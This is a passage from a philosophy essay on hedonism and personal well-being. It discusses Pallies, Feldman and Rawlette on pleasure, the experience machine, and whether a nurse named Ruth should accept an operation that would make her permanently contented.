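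Pallies imagines a young violinist who would be thrilled to have an audience's full attention. She gets so absorbed in playing at a party that she never notices whether anyone is listening. He says it is better for her if people are listening, although she feels the same either way. Likewise, the dying parent would be delighted by the thought of the daughter safely ashore, so on this view her safety is good for the parent even if no message ever comes.

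Feldman describes a version of hedonism that tries to capture this by counting pleasure in something true as ten times better than pleasure in something false. If a mistaken message gives the parent 1 point, a true one gives 10. But a parent who lies awake worrying about a daughter who is safe gets nothing from her safety, because there is no pleasure to multiply. Pallies's view is closer to what most parents would say.

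Pallies also argues that endorsement without pleasure does a person no good. In his example, Eva walks to work through the park because her parents told her it was better than walking through the city. She believes the walks are good for her and values them, but she takes no pleasure in them or in anything to do with the park. Pallies thinks she would lose nothing if she gradually stopped valuing them. The example is persuasive, but partly because Eva took the belief from her parents without thinking about it. It would be harder to say the same of someone who had thought carefully about justice and worked for it without ever enjoying the thought of success. Pallies has to say that caring about justice would not make success good for that person, although success might be good for everyone else.

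His theory counts against Nozick's machine, because the friends that the user enjoys there don't exist. If the surgeon's device produces a general glow that isn't about anything, the patient gets only the good of the pleasure. But if it makes the patient take pleasure in each thing they think about, they will enjoy the parking fine and the friend's funeral. Since both are real, the theory seems to imply that both are good for the patient.

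Pallies says that theories like his could exclude attitudes that are trivial or based on false beliefs, though he would rather not add such exceptions. Excluding false beliefs wouldn't help, since the patient knows that the friend is dead. A better response might be to count only pleasures that depend on what the thing enjoyed is like, as Vallentyne suggested for disapproval. The patient would enjoy the friend's recovery just as much as the funeral, so the enjoyment depends little on what either is like.

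### Why a hedonist might still say no

Even if hedonists are right about value, it doesn't follow that Ruth should have the operation. Sinhababu, Rawlette and Katz all think that other people's pleasure gives us reasons to act, just as our own does. Rawlette points out that pain seems to be a problem for anyone who can help, not only for the sufferer. She also doubts that any deep fact about personal identity makes your own future pain matter more than a stranger's. Katz suggests that if evolution discredits any of our values, the one it discredits may be our special concern for ourselves and our own group.

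Suppose Ruth is a nurse with 30 years to live, and would work for 20 of them. The operation would add 50 points a year to her pleasure, or 1,500 in all, but she would be too contented to notice when a patient was in pain. If she refuses it and keeps working, her patients gain 100 points a year they would not otherwise have, or 2,000 in all. A hedonist who counts everyone equally should tell her to refuse the operation now but have it when she retires, because it would then add 500 points over her last ten years. That advice could change if her friends and grandchildren would miss her enough to outweigh those 500 points.

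Rawlette gives further practical reasons to stay out of an experience machine. People inside can't detect or respond to threats to their future happiness, so they have to trust the machine and whoever looks after it. The surgeon's patients would still perceive the world around them, but they would be just as bad at protecting themselves if a fire alarm delighted them as much as a sunrise.

Hedonists also have practical reasons to condemn Allan. Rawlette argues that people make fewer disastrous mistakes if they follow general rules, such as respecting one another's rights, than if they try to calculate the best outcome each time. Nobody would invest much in their own life if a well-meaning neighbour could take it away. But she allows exceptions when it is overwhelmingly clear that breaking the rule would do far more good. If Allan were certain enough of the results, she would apparently have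 to let him put Phoebe in the machine, whereas Wendell would still object because Phoebe said no.

These reasons for refusing also depend on people having something useful to do. Rawlette imagines a machine we could trust completely, in a world where nobody needs our help, and says plugging in would then look "a lot less crazy". The mother who turned the surgeon down for her children's sake would have no hedonist reason to refuse if they were certain to be happy without her. She might still refuse because she wanted to know and care how their lives turned out.
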